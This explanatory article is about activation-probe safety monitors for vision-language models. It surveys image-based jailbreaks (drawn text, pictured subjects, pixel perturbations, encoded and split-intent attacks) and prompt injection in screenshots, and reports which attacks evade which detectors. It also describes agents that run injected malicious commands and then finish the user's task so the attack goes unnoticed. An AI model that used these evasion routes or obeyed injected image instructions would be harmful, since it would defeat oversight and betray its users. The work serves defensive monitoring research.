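# Activation-based safety monitors for vision-language models

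## What is an activation monitor, and where can it read a model that sees images?

An activation monitor judges a request to an AI model, or the model's answer, from numbers inside the model instead of from the words. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it represents each token as a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state or activation. The monitor takes one or more of these vectors and raises an alarm when they resemble those that harmful requests produce.

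Researchers developed activation monitors on models that take only text. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images and answers in text, which makes monitoring harder because the harm in a request may come only from the combination of image and words. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who sends a photograph of a dish and asks how to prepare and serve it. The question is harmless if the food is fresh and unsafe if it is spoiled, but a request only to describe the spoiled dish is harmless. To catch the unsafe combination, a monitor must read a hidden state that carries information about both the photograph and the question, and only some of the model's hidden states do.

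Developers want activation monitors mainly because they require little extra computation. The model already computes its hidden states, so the monitor only adds a small classifier, whereas a separate guard model would have to process the whole request again. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of such monitors in Google's models. A monitor can also act before the model starts answering, because the hidden states of the request are available by then. The abstract of *Activation Monitoring*, a paper on text models, reports that these simple classifiers were competitive with strong text classifiers and that the errors of the two were uncorrelated, which is a reason to run both. For VLMs, most of the direct evidence comes from open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) with 2 to 13 billion parameters, and the results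 may not hold for the much larger commercial systems.

### From photograph to hidden state

Suppose a user sends the photograph of the spoiled dish to LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM common in research, and asks "How should I serve this?" *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model processes an image. Software crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. A vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector. LLaVA uses the encoder from CLIP, a system trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The encoder can combine information from all the patches when it computes each vector, so the vector for one corner of the plate may include information about the rest of the picture.

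The language model can't take these vectors directly because its inputs must be the same size as its word embeddings. A small network called the projector, or adapter, converts them into vectors of that size, called image tokens. *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes a configuration in which the encoder produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the projector turns each one into a vector of 5,120 numbers. In the first LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projector was a single trained matrix. Although image tokens are the same size as word embeddings, Neo and colleagues note that they don't yield sensible words when decoded through the model's vocabulary at the point where they enter the language model.

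The language model now receives a single sequence, 576 image tokens followed by the text tokens of the question. Each layer updates the vector at every position by adding two things to it:

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what attention collects from other positions, and $f_i^l$ is the output of a small network that processes each position separately. During prefill, the whole input passes through all the layers once. This produces a hidden state for every position at every layer before the model generates the first word of its answer. With some 600 positions and a few dozen layers, the designer of a monitor has around twenty thousand vectors to choose from.

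*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats this plan as the minimal template, but not every VLM follows it. *Visual Instruction Tuning* mentions more elaborate connections between encoder and language model, such as Flamingo's gated cross-attention, where extra layers give the language model access to the image features and the text sequence need not contain any image tokens. Emu3 uses a discrete vocabulary shared by images and text, whereas Qwen3-VL feeds continuous image vectors into the language model, as LLaVA does. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) had to work around this difference when comparing Emu3 and Qwen3-VL. Where to read a VLM depends on its layout, and the claims below concern models that put image tokens into the sequence.

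### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the hidden states of a model while leaving the model itself unchanged. The simplest is linear. It multiplies each number in a hidden state $h$ by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

The monitor raises an alarm when the score $s$ exceeds a threshold. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Let $w = (0.8, -0.5, 0.3)$, $b = -0.2$ and $h = (1.0, 0.2, 0.5)$. The products are 0.8, −0.1 and 0.15, which sum to 0.85, and adding $b$ gives a score of 0.65. With a threshold of 0.4, this request triggers the alarm. Another request with $h = (0.4, 0.6, 0.5)$ scores −0.03 and passes. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far along that direction a state lies.

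To find $w$, researchers run a set of labelled requests through the model and save the hidden state at one chosen layer and position. They then look for the weights that best reproduce the labels. Zhang and colleagues use ridge regression, which picks $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i (w \cdot h_i + b - y_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ marks request $i$ as harmful or harmless and $\lambda$, which they set to 10, penalises large weights. The penalty matters because there are often more weights than examples. With several thousand weights and several hundred requests, an unpenalised fit can reproduce the training labels perfectly and still have learned nothing of use. Other teams choose other losses (Kramár and colleagues minimise cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers that output probabilities), but the product has the same form.

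After fitting a probe, Zhang and colleagues set its alarm threshold by scoring a separate set of harmless requests and taking the 95th percentile, the score that only 5% of them exceed. This step needs no harmful examples, but it is a bit fragile, since with 300 harmless requests the threshold depends on the fifteen or so highest scores. Zhang and colleagues used between 264 and 343 harmless requests, and on new images from the same benchmarks their probes flagged 2.2% to 6.7% of harmless requests.

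### How to grade a monitor

Take nine invented scores. Four harmful requests get 0.9, 0.65, 0.5 and 0.3, and five harmless ones get 0.55, 0.35, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Both depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
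|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.40 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.60 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

A recall figure therefore means little without the false-positive rate. Most users of a real service ask for nothing harmful, so even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms. If 10 requests in 10,000 are harmful, a 5% false-positive rate gives about 500 false alarms and at most 10 true ones.

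AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The nine scores come from four harmful and five harmless requests, which form 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful requests at 0.9 and 0.65 each score above all five harmless ones, the one at 0.5 scores above four, and the one at 0.3 scores above three. The harmful request therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

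AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when the alarm stops working. Adding 1 to all nine scores leaves the AUROC at 0.85, but a threshold of 0.4 then flags every request, harmless or harmful.

### The refusal direction

One way to get a useful direction without regression is to average the hidden states of harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and subtract the average for harmless requests, which it should answer. If the harmful average is $(1.0, 0.2, 0.5)$ and the harmless one is $(0.2, 0.6, 0.5)$, the difference is $(0.8, -0.4, 0)$. The third number is zero because it is the same in both averages. A new hidden state's score is its position along this direction, so the method is a linear probe whose weights come from subtraction.

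Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this for 13 open text models of up to 72 billion parameters, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed one difference for each layer and each template token after the instruction (the fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's), then kept the one that best controlled refusal. Removing that direction from the hidden states lowered the models' refusal rates on harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for a list of the health benefits of yoga. The direction therefore affects whether the models refuse, rather than only correlating with refusal.

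One complication for monitors is how examples are sorted into the groups whose activations are averaged. Arditi and colleagues sorted requests by content, whereas *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026), which computes a refusal direction in VLMs, sorts cases by whether the model abstained or answered. The most important case for a safety monitor is a harmful request that the model answers despite its training. Sorting by content puts this request in the harmful group, while sorting by behaviour puts it in the answered group.

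Subtraction and regression can also give different directions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the direction of a fitted probe with the difference of means, using refusals and wrong answers from a text model with hidden states of 2,048 numbers. The cosine between the two was 0.46, where 1 would mean the same direction and chance would give about 0.02. Unlike subtraction, regression gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. Two monitors built from the same examples can therefore classify the same request differently.

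### Why reading position matters

A language model generates text from left to right, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. A causal mask enforces this by setting the attention weight on every later position to zero.

Consider what that does to an image token when the image comes first. On entry its vector depends on the photograph alone. In the first layer it can collect information only from itself and earlier image tokens, so its new vector again depends on the photograph alone, and the same holds at the second layer and all the way up. The user's question comes later in the sequence and never reaches it. "How should I serve this?" and "What is in this picture?" leave identical hidden states at all 576 image positions, and no classifier on those states, however sophisticated, can tell the two requests apart. (Text that comes before the image does reach the image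 tokens. That includes a developer's standing instructions and, in a longer conversation, the earlier turns.)

Zhang and colleagues checked this on two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. They kept the image, replaced the user's prompt with a neutral placeholder or the prompt from another example, and recorded the largest change in any image-token state. The largest change was exactly 0.0 at every layer they examined. When the prompt came before the image, the same swaps changed the states by up to 155.7.

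The architecture guarantees the zero, so the result is best read as a test of whether the researchers extracted the right numbers. An earlier run nearly misled them because its prompts had different lengths, and Qwen3-VL's image-token states moved by up to about 5, as if the question could affect the image tokens that came before it. The cause was rounding. Graphics processors add numbers in a different order when the input has a different length, and in 16-bit arithmetic the order slightly changes the result. The discrepancy then grows layer by layer. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with filler text that contained no request, which moved the states at the deepest layer by 2.60, more than the 2.06 that came from deleting the request. The difference vanished once they padded all prompts to a common length. Anyone who repeats the check without padding would probably see the same false effect.

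The masking also makes it less useful to average a probe's scores over all positions, a common practice in text monitoring. With 576 image tokens and a question of 20 tokens, the image accounts for almost 97% of the average, and its scores are the same whatever the user asks. Averaging could also hide small objects. Neo and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 keeps information about an object mostly at the image tokens where the object sits. When they blanked out those tokens and their neighbours, 33 on average, the model stopped mentioning the object in 72% of the descriptions that had previously included it. Blanking out 40 random tokens had the same effect in 2%. Neo and colleagues did not test harmful content, but an average over the whole picture could easily dilute such a local signal.

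The natural alternative is the final prompt token, which can attend to the whole image and the whole request. Zhang and colleagues call it the earliest prefill state that depends on both, though the last token of the user's own text, only a few template tokens earlier, can already attend to both.

Those few template tokens matter, at least in text models. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared hidden states at the last token of the instruction and the last template token in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the models wrongly accepted harmful instructions, the states at the last instruction token were closer to those of refused harmful requests, but at the last template token they were closer to those of harmless requests that the model had answered. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused showed the reverse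 pattern. These models seem to represent harmfulness first and form the decision to refuse over the template tokens. Consistent with this, removing those tokens lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%.

Harmful requests that the model is about to answer are the ones a monitor is meant to catch, but they can look harmless at the last token position. Reading the activations a few tokens earlier may work better. Experiments on text models can't show whether the same split exists in VLMs.

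The layer a monitor reads matters as well as the position. The final token can attend to the image from the first layer on, but much of the image information it uses seems to arrive in later layers. Neo and colleagues stopped the final token from attending to an object's tokens and their neighbours, a band of layers at a time, on 100 questions about objects in images. Blocking attention in the first ten layers had no effect on LLaVA-1.5's accuracy, while blocking it in layers 15 to 24 cut accuracy to 82% of its former level. A probe on the final token at an early layer may therefore read an activation that doesn't yet contain information from the relevant part of the image. But naming an object is a much simpler task than judging a request, so safety information may arrive at different layers.

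Access to both the image and the request doesn't guarantee that a probe will score better. On VSCBench, a public set of image-and-request pairs for testing safety judgements, Zhang and colleagues' best probe on Qwen3-VL's image tokens reached an AUROC of 0.93, while their best probe on the final prompt token, which can draw on both inputs, reached only 0.85. The image-token probe could score well without access to the request because VSCBench's labels follow the photograph.

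## What new ways of attack does image input open?

VSCBench places the harm in the photograph, but an attacker can also put it in the words, or make it arise only when the picture and words are combined, and can disguise it in either place. The usual aim is a jailbreak, an input that gets a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. Researchers measure jailbreaks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce such an answer. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses, 58 of which involved images or video.

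### How pixels differ from words

Text comes in fixed pieces. An attacker can swap one token for another, but there is no slightly different version of a token. Pixels, by contrast, vary almost continuously. LLaVA-1.5 takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 338,688 numbers, and each can go up or down a little. If $x$ is the original picture and $\delta$ the change, the model receives

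$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every colour value } j$$

With $\varepsilon = 16/255$, no colour value changes by more than about 6% of its range. People rarely notice such a change, but 338,688 small changes can add up to a large effect inside the model. Anyone who has the model's parameters can calculate how each change affects the probability of a given answer. The same calculation works poorly for text because tokens are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work by Carlini and colleagues that found altered images more effective than optimised text for this reason.

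Image tokens also need not resemble any word, as Neo and colleagues found in LLaVA. Gong and colleagues argue that such tokens are "only semantically but not safely aligned" with word embeddings. The projector is trained to match pictures to the meanings of words, so the model can answer questions about a picture of a weapon. But the model learned to refuse from sentences, and that training may not carry over to vectors that no sentence produces. This argument fits models like LLaVA best, because their developers attached an image encoder to a finished language model. Developers can also include images in safety training. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) mentions VLGuard, a set of safe and unsafe image-text examples made for that purpose. Such training should narrow the safety gap between text and images, and results on newer models suggest that the gap has narrowed for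 some attacks.

### Harmful words drawn in the image

This family of attacks began with FigStep, which puts the harmful request in the picture as printed words. The typed text only asks for help with what the picture shows, so a filter that checks only typed text does not detect the request. Gong and colleagues tried the attack on six open models from 2023, including versions of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and it succeeded in 82.5% of attempts on average. They found three defences ineffective, including one that uses text-recognition software to copy the words out of the picture and pass them to the filter. They also built variants of the attack to get past text recognition.

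Newer models do better against drawn words. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the same 272 harmful aims in typed and drawn form, with the rest of the input matched. On average, the typed requests succeeded in 50.7% of attempts and the drawn ones in 40.6%. Models sometimes misread the drawn words, but excluding misunderstood requests narrows the gap only slightly, to 50.9% against 42.3%.

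Results varied widely between models. Switching between typed and drawn words changed the success rate by 50.5 percentage points on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and by 0.8 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across all conditions, the success rate ranged from 2.2% on GPT-5 to 78.4% on GLM-4.6V. The GPT-5 figure may be less reliable because GPT-5 also judged every answer, including its own.

Models failed to understand only about 4% of the drawn requests, so in nearly all cases the meaning of the request must reach the hidden states, even though it never reaches a text filter. An activation monitor could therefore detect these requests, although a probe trained on typed requests may not.

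### Pictures that supply the subject or an excuse

In another family of attacks, the picture shows the harmful object or activity and the text refers to it in neutral words. The two standard collections are MM-SafetyBench and HADES, both from 2024. According to *MME-Safety* (2026), MM-SafetyBench has about 5,000 items in 13 categories and HADES has 700 items in 5 categories. *SafeRI* (2026) describes HADES as a benchmark that transfers harmful intent to crafted images and amplifies it there. Some MM-SafetyBench images contain printed words, so it overlaps with the FigStep family.

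A user can put the harmful subject of a request in an image, so that a text filter receives only an ordinary question about a picture. A monitor on the image tokens could detect the harmful subject, but it could not detect what the user asks about that subject if the image comes before the question.

This older style of attack still works on fairly recent open models. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on 202 MM-SafetyBench questions. The attack succeeded least often on Qwen3-VL-8B (34.2%) and most often on Pixtral Large (54.0%). Size didn't help much. Qwen3-VL-235B, with almost thirty times as many parameters as the 8B version, gave unsafe answers to 36.1% of the questions. The question categories range from malware to political lobbying, so these rates combine answers of very different severity.

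A picture can also help an attack without showing anything harmful. Wang and colleagues kept the harmful request the same and changed only the picture beside it:

| Picture beside the request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8% |
| Nature scene | 35.5% |
| Random noise | 35.5% |
| Blank | 37.0% |
| Dangerous context | 43.2% |
| Identity credential | 45.2% |
| Authorisation document | 47.7% |

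An irrelevant picture made little difference, so the effect seems to come from what the picture means. A document that appears to authorise the request had more effect than a picture of the danger itself. A text filter still has a good chance of catching the request, at least if the attacker types it, because the filter can read the harmful words. The picture may matter more for an activation monitor, because authorisation documents shifted Gemma-3-12B's hidden state at the end of the prompt, where many probes read. Wording had a larger effect than any picture, with a gap of more than 40 points between the most and least successful ways of phrasing a request.

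People who write attacks by hand use all these methods. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) compares text-only and image versions of 363 attack scenarios by 26 experienced testers. Of the image versions, 211 paired harmful text with a harmless image, 89 put text into the image, and 63 paired a harmful image with a harmless or ambiguous caption. Ford and colleagues sent both versions in English and Spanish to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni between October 2025 and January 2026. Human raters judged the answers under a strict standard, where any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a successful attack. The image versions succeeded in 24.4% of cases and the text versions in 26.0%.

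Ford and colleagues also report that success rates fell in three of the four model families since the previous generation. Their comparison sets English and Spanish results for the new models against English results alone for the old ones. The English results for the image versions show a less uniform change:

| Model family | Previous model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (3.5 Sonnet, Sonnet 4.5) | 7.0% | 10.9% |
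| GPT (GPT-4o, GPT-5) | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Pixtral (12B, Large) | 61.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen (VL Plus, Omni) | 45.4% | 31.9% |

The two weakest families improved, while the two strongest got somewhat worse on images. Differences between the raters in the two studies could partly explain this, but the figures don't support a general claim that newer models resist image attacks better.

### Small pixel changes

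This family of attacks directly exploits the fact that pixel values are continuous. Qi and colleagues introduced the visual adversarial examples that later studies use as the standard case. Each is an ordinary-looking picture whose pixels have been changed to make harmful answers more likely. In the version Jia and colleagues describe, the attacker changes only the picture. If the text contains the harmful request, a text filter can still catch it, but nothing in the text explains why the model complies. Gong and colleagues note that altered pictures can also steer a model towards an answer the attacker chose in advance. The text may then be harmless.

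Attackers have to design the changes to the image, since random noise raised the success rate by less than one percentage point in Wang and colleagues' test. Designing them normally requires access to the model's parameters, so open models are the most exposed. Some attackers optimise an image against several open models, hoping it will also work on a closed one.

*JaiLIP* (2025) is a recent method of this kind. Its altered pictures looked about as close to the original as pictures with a limit of 16/255, yet they drew more toxic answers than a standard method did with a limit of 64/255. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, a news article from the researchers' university, reports nearly twice as many harmful responses. The two models tested, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how often such pictures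 would work on current systems.

An activation monitor may detect an attack that alters an image's pixels by the unusual image tokens this produces, or by the trace that any harmful text still leaves at the text positions. But an attacker who can optimise pixels against the model can also optimise them against the monitor if they know its parameters.

### Transformed and encoded content

Some attacks change the form of harmful content and rely on the model to interpret it. JOOD transforms images so that the input falls outside what the safety training covered. MML encodes the harmful content and has the model decode it. A text filter receives harmless-looking text or decoding instructions, and an image filter receives input unlike its training examples.

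Encoding could also cause trouble for activation monitors. If the model works out the request only while it writes its answer, the hidden states from prefill may not yet represent the request. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, offer some evidence on this. They tested several detectors on five attacks, including HiddenDetect, which compares hidden states with a refusal direction. Its AUROC varied widely:

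| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES (harmful pictures) | 0.998 | 0.915 | 0.964 |
| Qi and colleagues (pixel changes) | 0.993 | 0.744 | 0.977 |
| UMK (pixel changes plus a text suffix) | 0.931 | 0.533 | 0.968 |
| JOOD (transformed content) | 0.958 | 0.851 | 0.886 |
| MML (encoded content) | 0.453 | 0.337 | 0.913 |

HiddenDetect easily detected harmful pictures on all three models, but on two of the models it did worse than guessing at detecting the MML attack. Reversing the score would not help, because the monitor would then miss the other attacks.

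Despite this failure, the model's internals may still contain a sign of the attack. GradSafe, a detector that uses gradients (how the model's output would change with its parameters), scored at least 0.99 on MML on all three models. It failed on a different attack, UMK, with an AUROC of 0.056 on LLaVA. Liang and colleagues' own detector reads hidden states and scored at least 0.9997 on every attack, although it had seen none of them in training. Those figures come from the detector's developers, and encoded prompts look so unlike ordinary questions that a detector might separate the two without detecting harm.

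### Intent split between image and text

An attacker can also split harmful content between the image and the text so that neither looks harmful alone. Jia and colleagues give HIMRD as an example of this method. A text filter and an image filter can each classify their half correctly and still let the attack through.

Where a monitor reads activations matters most for attacks that split a request between the image and the text. When the image comes first, only activations at the text tokens can represent the complete request, and only after the model has related the two halves. That may happen in later layers or only during the answer. None of the five attacks Liang and colleagues tested split a request this way, so their near-perfect scores don't show whether a monitor would detect one that did.

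*MME-Safety* tested 17 recent models and found them still vulnerable to sophisticated disguises that span image and text. Step-by-step reasoning made the final answers riskier, possibly because the model reassembles the disguised request as it reasons.

### Instructions hidden in images that an assistant reads

Prompt injection differs from the attacks described so far because the attacker is someone other than the user. The user asks for something harmless, and the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads while carrying out the request, such as a web page, a receipt or a screenshot. These instructions conflict with the user's request, whereas the typed text and drawn words in a FigStep attack work together.

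Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, put written instructions into photographs from COCO, a public image collection, and sent the images to GPT-4-turbo. When the words were easy to see, the 12 phrasings succeeded in 73% to 100% of cases. When the words had to be hard for people to notice, the best configuration succeeded in 64% of cases, and another way of hiding them never exceeded 25%.

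The 64% success rate is for GPT-4-turbo, a model from 2023, and success meant only that the model printed a fixed, harmless phrase instead of describing the photograph. No text prompt accompanied the photographs, so the hidden instruction didn't have to override a user's request. The experiment shows that the model would follow words few people would notice, but not how often such words would cause harm in a working assistant.

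*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all far newer than GPT-4-turbo. It reports a success rate of at least 47% at getting them to make malicious tool calls (commands that a model sends to other software). Success rates for extracting private information were substantially higher. Some text injections that had failed alone also worked when combined with injected images.

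Agents that operate a phone or a computer view many screenshots, so they see a lot of content written by strangers. *MIRAGE* (2026) placed injected content in screens from ten phone applications, and all five agents it tested were vulnerable. Realistic injections succeeded no more reliably than crude ones, so a filter that looks for visual oddities would not be enough. *MIRAGE* didn't measure how often the agents fail at the same tasks without an attack, so some of the apparent successes may have been ordinary mistakes.

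The injected content need not contain words. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) optimised a small patch of a screenshot and traced its effects on the actions of open computer-use agents. In some successful cases, the agent ran a malicious command and then carried on with the user's original task, so a user who checked only whether the task was finished would not have noticed the attack. This is also newer evidence that optimised pixels can cause harm in systems other than the chatbots of 2023.

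These cases are difficult for a monitor because the user's request is harmless and the injected instruction may also seem harmless out of context. "Send this file to the following address," for example, is a normal thing to ask of an assistant. A probe trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones may therefore have nothing to detect. It would be better to detect whether the model is following an instruction that came from the image rather than from the user, and a monitor would have to check this at each new screenshot.

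### Models that crop or redraw images while reasoning

While working on an answer, some newer systems may crop a picture, enlarge part of it or draw on it with an external tool, then process the result as a new image. A monitor that is applied only to the original prompt never receives these later image tokens. Each returned image is another route for an attack.

The available measurements, however, show that attacks succeed less often after tool use. Tian and colleagues first had models solve a harmless visual task with an image tool. They then asked one of the 202 MM-SafetyBench questions in the same conversation and compared the results with direct answers. As a control, they replaced the tool session with a text-only turn.

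| Model | Direct answer | After a text-only turn | After image-tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.2% | 33.2% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.6% | 38.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 36.1% | 38.1% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.0% | 44.1% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.1% | 43.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 41.6% | 44.1% | 34.7% |
| Pixtral Large | 54.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the drop from 34.2% to 22.3% means about 45 unsafe answers instead of 69. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because repeated runs of the tool condition on this model gave rates from 19.8% to 24.8%, but the rate fell for all seven models. The content of the returned image seems to matter little. When Tian and colleagues replaced it with an unsafe-looking picture on Qwen3-VL-235B, the rate was 26.2%, and with white or noisy images it was 25.7%.

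The experiment did not test the most important case for image attacks, in which a model uses the tool on the attack picture. The models used it only on an earlier, harmless picture. Enlarging a picture with hidden words might help a model recognise the attack, or it might make the words easier to obey.

Tian and colleagues also found that a linear readout of Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states separated safe from unsafe answers with an AUROC of up to 0.850 when the model answered directly and up to 0.942 after tool use. Shifting the hidden states along the direction learned from direct answers cut attack success on direct answers from 36.6% to 23.8%, so the direction influences behaviour. Shifting them along the direction learned after tool use cut it only to 34.5%. Tool use may thus make the model easier to monitor, but a probe and threshold fitted to direct answers could need refitting for conversations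 that involve tools.

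## Does a safety signal learned from text carry over to images?

The language model in a VLM like LLaVA learned from text to refuse harmful requests before its developers attached the image encoder. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* that collecting safety examples with images takes much more human effort than collecting text. Developers of monitors would therefore like to train a probe on text requests and use it unchanged on requests with images. This works only if a harmful request produces similar hidden states whether it is given as text or with an image.

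Take the earlier example of a harmful request with the hidden state $h = (1.0, 0.2, 0.5)$, which scored 0.65 against a threshold of 0.4. Suppose that attaching an image moves this state by $\delta = (-0.5, 0.3, 0)$, to $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. The score is now

$$s = 0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.10$$

and the alarm stays silent, although the request is as harmful as before. For any linear probe, the shift changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, here −0.55. A large shift at right angles to $w$ would do no damage, while a small one along $w$ could disable the monitor.

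Whether the probe can be repaired depends on how images change the scores of harmless requests. If images move every hidden state by the same $\delta$, the harmless request that scored −0.03 now scores −0.58. The scores keep the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, and recalibrating the monitor by lowering its threshold from 0.4 to −0.15 is enough to restore the old decisions.

Harm that comes from the picture itself may be a worse problem. Suppose a harmful picture changes the harmless state $(-0.1, 0.9, 0.5)$ by $(0.5, 0.8, 0)$. The probe's score stays at −0.58, because 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0. No threshold on this probe can separate the two states, even though they are clearly different, but a probe trained on examples with images could separate them.

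### Knowing, detecting and refusing

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who sends a photograph of a pistol and asks for tips on swapping the components of "this mechanical item". Qwen3-VL-8B replied that the item was a firearm and then gave the tips. It had identified what made the request risky but did not refuse.

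A text-trained probe can flag a request that the model goes on to answer. It can also miss a danger that the model describes correctly, because the probe was trained on text and the image may have changed the hidden state in a direction the probe doesn't measure. We therefore need different measurements to show that the information is present, that a text-trained probe can detect it, and that the model acts on it.

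Xiao and colleagues read 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe answers. Half came from VLSBench, where the text is harmless and the danger is in the image, and half from SIUO, where the image and text are harmless separately but unsafe together. In 63% of cases, the model responded to the risky element without raising concern. In the other 37%, it seemed to overlook the element. For instance, when a user asked how to make a message clear in a high-pressure situation and attached a picture of a woman pointing a gun at a man, the model gave ordinary communication advice.

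So in most of these failures, the information was somewhere in the model by the time it answered. That is encouraging for a monitor, but the information may not have been at the final prompt token during prefill. In the other 37%, the model may still have represented the gun without mentioning it.

### Models refuse less when the harm is in the picture

Xu and colleagues provided early evidence of the gap in behaviour. They collected 20,531 images of guns, knives, blood, pornography, insulting gestures, alcohol and cigarettes, and had a VLM write a caption for each. They then asked three VLMs to describe the toxic content of either the image or the caption, and put the captions to the underlying language models as well. These are the refusal rates for guns:

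| VLM | Caption, language model alone | Caption, VLM | Image, VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 52.5% | 51.9% | 2.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 39.5% | 39.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.4% | 86.9% | 5.7% |

Adding vision to the models barely changed how often they refused text, but they rarely refused images. Across all seven categories, no model refused more than 5.7% of the images. Qwen-VL-Chat refused 83.3% of the captions about alcohol but only 5.5% of the matching images. Some of the test items are odd because they pose little danger, such as describing a photograph of a beer, but that can't explain the difference between captions and images.

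The gap persists in newer models when the image shows the danger. In a pilot test by Xiao and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B gave safe answers to 98.3% of requests with the harm in the text and 53.3% of those with the harm in the image. They also tested the model on HoliSafe, a benchmark that sorts items by where the harm lies. It gave unsafe answers to 33.3% of items with harmful text and a safe image, and to 92.5% of items with safe text and a harmful image. These HoliSafe groups contain different requests, unlike Xu and colleagues' matched pairs. The scoring also looked only for refusal phrases, so a helpful answer with a good warning could count as unsafe.

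In *MMJailBench*, harmful requests written in the image succeeded less often on average than the same requests typed. Current models read printed words well, so a request written in an image is close to an ordinary text request once the model has read it. With a picture of a pistol, the model must recognise the object and connect it to a question that doesn't name it. A text-trained probe may therefore do better on requests written in images than on pictured objects, although refusal rates alone can't establish that.

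### Even a blank image can move the hidden states

Liu, Shang and colleagues, in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, looked for the cause inside the model. They used 1,110 harmful questions from a set called VLSafe, each paired with a harmless photograph that isn't needed to answer it. LLaVA-1.5-7B received every question in five versions:

| Input | Unsafe answers |
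|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.9% |
| Question and a caption of the photograph | 5.5% |
| Question and the photograph | 61.5% |
| Question and a blank image | 56.9% |
| Question and the photograph with heavy noise | 57.2% |

Adding a picture eliminated most of the refusals, even though the harmful words were still there. What the picture showed made little difference.

This extreme result may apply only to older models. A blank picture made little difference on the mostly newer models in *MMJailBench*. Even on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the effect was much smaller for a second set of 330 prompts written as jailbreaks. Unsafe answers to those prompts rose from 12.7% without an image to 21.5% with one.

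Liu and colleagues then took the hidden state of the last input token at the top layer and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and ShareGPT4V, inputs with and without an image formed clearly separate groups when plotted along the two main directions. The presence of an image is therefore one of the largest differences between hidden states, but the plot doesn't show how much of that difference lies along a safety probe's $w$ and would therefore change its score.

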